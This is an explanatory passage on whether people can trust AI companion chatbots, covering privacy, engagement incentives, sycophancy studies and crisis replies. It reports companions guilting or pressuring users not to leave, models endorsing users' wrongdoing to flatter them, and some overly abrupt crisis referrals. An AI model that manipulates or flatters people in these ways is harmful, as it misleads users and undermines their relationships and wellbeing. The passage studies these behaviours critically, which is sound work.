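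Few of the Reddit discussions dealt with privacy directly. Users who did raise it worried that Luka would sell their conversations or use them for advertising. Some held back during sexual role play in case later rules or laws counted against them. Others wanted Replika to know more about them and hoped to connect it to their calendars and health apps. The posts are evidence of users' fears, but not of actual misuse of their data. Gossip usually stays among people who know the speaker, whereas a company's records could reach advertisers, hackers or authorities, who may care little about the user but could see everything they ever typed.

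A company can also change the product. The harms that Henriksen and colleagues found mostly followed updates, including the removal of erotic role play in 2023. Characters forgot names, turned hostile or ended the relationship. One declared its love and then immediately talked about divorce. Many users blamed the company, Luka, rather than the character, and one thought it was exploiting the characters too. They had learned to trust the two separately, although Luka controls both. The sample probably overstates how common such harms are, because half of its posts were the forum's most popular from 2023, the year of the removal.

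Companies may also profit when people talk for longer. Smith and colleagues note that Microsoft judged its companion chatbot XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session, which rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. Sessions could have grown longer because the conversations got better or because users found it harder to stop. A company that relies on this count has little reason to care which, since the count rises either way.

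### Pressure to stay

A companion can try to prolong a conversation when the user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes a test for this in which a GPT model wrote the user's side of conversations on several apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After the companion had replied four times, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and checked whether the companion's reply was manipulative.

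The manipulative answers fell into six types. Some companions hinted at a reward for staying, which plays on the fear of missing out. Others implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, pressed the user with questions, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. All five platforms in the audit mentioned earlier used such tactics.

A friend who pleads for one more drink usually wants the company and will lose sleep too. A chatbot gains nothing from another hour of conversation, but the company that owns it may. It's unclear whether companies design chatbots' pleas to keep talking or the pleas emerge from training on human conversation. Either way, they are a reason to doubt that the app's apparent care serves the user.

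### Accepting a feeling or approving an action

Caring replies can also be dishonest. Suppose the nurse promised to help a friend move house but cancelled that morning after a terrible shift, and the friend called her selfish. The nurse tells her chatbot that she is furious and that her friend should apologise.

A reply that validates her feelings might be: "You'd just come off an awful shift, so that must have stung. She may have been panicking about how to manage without you. Have you spoken since?"

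A reply that endorses her action might be: "You did nothing wrong. You put your health first, and a real friend would have understood. She owes you an apology."

The first reply accepts the nurse's anger without deciding who was right. The second judges two people after hearing from only one of them. The second reply may well feel better, so the nurse can't use her relief to tell which reply is more honest.

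The second reply is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, point out that a model can flatter people while contradicting them. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the answer "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but protects their self-image.

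### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to mean percentage points, because it is the average for three sets of messages (48, 51 and 47). On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, so the models' rate would be about 87%. These rates leave out replies that took no clear position, which made up most of a typical model's replies.

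The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In one post described by The Decoder, the poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

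These tests took place in 2025, and companies have replaced many of the models since. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested newer models in April and May 2026. It used 1,000 quarrels from the same forum and presented each one from both sides, in separate conversations. In one version of a quarrel, a 15-year-old was angry that her mother had gone to a bar without making dinner. In the other, the mother asked whether she had been wrong to go. If a model tells each of them that she was not in the wrong, it has told both what they wanted to hear.

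| Model | Cleared both sides in the consumer app | Cleared both sides through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app the public uses than through the interface most researchers use, so laboratory tests may understate the sycophancy users experience. But the test forced a one-word verdict, which doesn't suit quarrels that are nobody's fault. An ordinary reply could be more balanced.

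Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. It was also sycophantic more often when users argued with it (18%) than when they didn't (9%), and they argued most often about relationships. A person who keeps insisting that her partner is to blame may therefore eventually get the answer she wants.

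Anthropic used these patterns to train later models, and says that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in a test on relationship advice. Although the company was assessing its own product, with another Claude model as the judge, the result suggests that developers can reduce the problem. Progress across the industry is less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 102 models, including some of the leading ones of September 2026. All favoured the user's first inclination, and this tendency has not clearly risen or fallen since 2024.

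### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery.

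People trusted the flattering chatbot more, even though they had less reason to. In the live experiment, they rated its competence and dependability 8% higher and its moral qualities, such as truthfulness and goodwill, 9% higher. They were also 13% more willing to use it again. Some called it objective or honest, although the researchers had instructed it to take the user's side.

The study's design probably exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few friends are that harsh, and some of the difference in trust may come from people's dislike of condemnation. The researchers didn't include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

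Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot in an experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that condemnation explains part of the earlier gap, though the two teams measured different outcomes.

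The main trial lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 Americans. Those who discussed personal problems with a flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social contact than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with people. The difference is small, and the researchers had classed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Users of the flattering chatbot also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. Friends may seem less satisfying by comparison because it takes more work to understand them and be understood.

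### Do people want flattery, and can a warning help?

In another of their experiments, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but not that its advice was the most useful. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. Users may therefore know which chatbot is more honest and still choose the one that seems to care more.

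Ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most people like. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people trusted a deliberately objective chatbot less than an ordinary one, but trusted extra-flattering versions no more than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable.

Warning people about a chatbot's flattery doesn't seem to be enough to make them resist it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot slightly less than the others did, but felt just as understood. The warning didn't reliably make them less convinced that they were right or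 more willing to resolve the quarrel.

Sycophantic advice doesn't always entrench people's views. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share. An ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. But people who first leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they used the chatbot than if they decided without one, probably because they learned something from its arguments. Learning this way is harder in a quarrel, because the most important missing information is often the other person's account, which the chatbot doesn't have.

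### Replies in a crisis

Reliability matters most when someone is in danger, and the limited evidence on how chatbots respond then is worrying. None of the 29 chatbots in the test mentioned earlier gave an adequate crisis response. Henriksen and colleagues recount two extreme cases. A 14-year-old boy who used Character.AI died by suicide, and a lawsuit alleges that the chatbot manipulated him. In 2021, a Replika user tried to break into Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II, reportedly with the chatbot's support. These cases are too few to show how often such harm occurs.

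Honest advice can also matter more when someone is distressed. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested how strongly six commercial models encouraged people about to make a hasty decision. Only Claude Opus was more cautious when people were emotionally vulnerable. In one example, it acknowledged the person's conviction but declined to say "Yes, good choice". It asked whether they wanted to go somewhere new or mainly to escape, and suggested that they might want someone to agree because they were exhausted.

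A reply can also fail by being too cautious. For example, abrupt referrals have hurt some ChatGPT users. Even a chatbot that responds kindly and suggests the right person to call can't check in person on a user who stops answering.

### What a fair comparison would measure

Friends can also let people down by taking sides, repeating secrets or missing calls. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the chatbot's replies, flattery influenced them just as much, and they trusted the writer more. A flattering friend could therefore do as much damage as a flattering chatbot. The researchers also compared 11 models with humans, but the human answers came from Reddit users and advice columnists, who had no friendship to protect. A friend who has to see the person again may be much less frank, so the 49-point gap between the models and these humans doesn't show that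 chatbots are more sycophantic than friends.

Researchers could test this by recruiting pairs of people who had quarrelled. Each person would describe the quarrel to a close friend and to a chatbot, and the researchers would count how often the friends told both people they were right and how often the chatbot did. Months later, they could check whether each pair had made up.

For confidences, researchers would need to compare how often friends and companies let private information out, who learned it and what harm followed. For a crisis, they should compare the chatbot with whoever the person could have reached at that hour, which may be nobody, and measure whether the person got to safety. In each case, they should also ask people beforehand how much they trust the friend and the chatbot. If the trust was well founded, it should predict who was honest, discreet and there when needed.

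Comparing one chatbot with one friend would still overlook that people can ask more than one friend. If the nurse's first friend simply takes her side, a second may tell her to apologise. Asking the same chatbot again is less likely to get her a different answer. When Klem and Peters put each pair of accounts to the consumer apps three times, 91% of the pairs got the same result every time.
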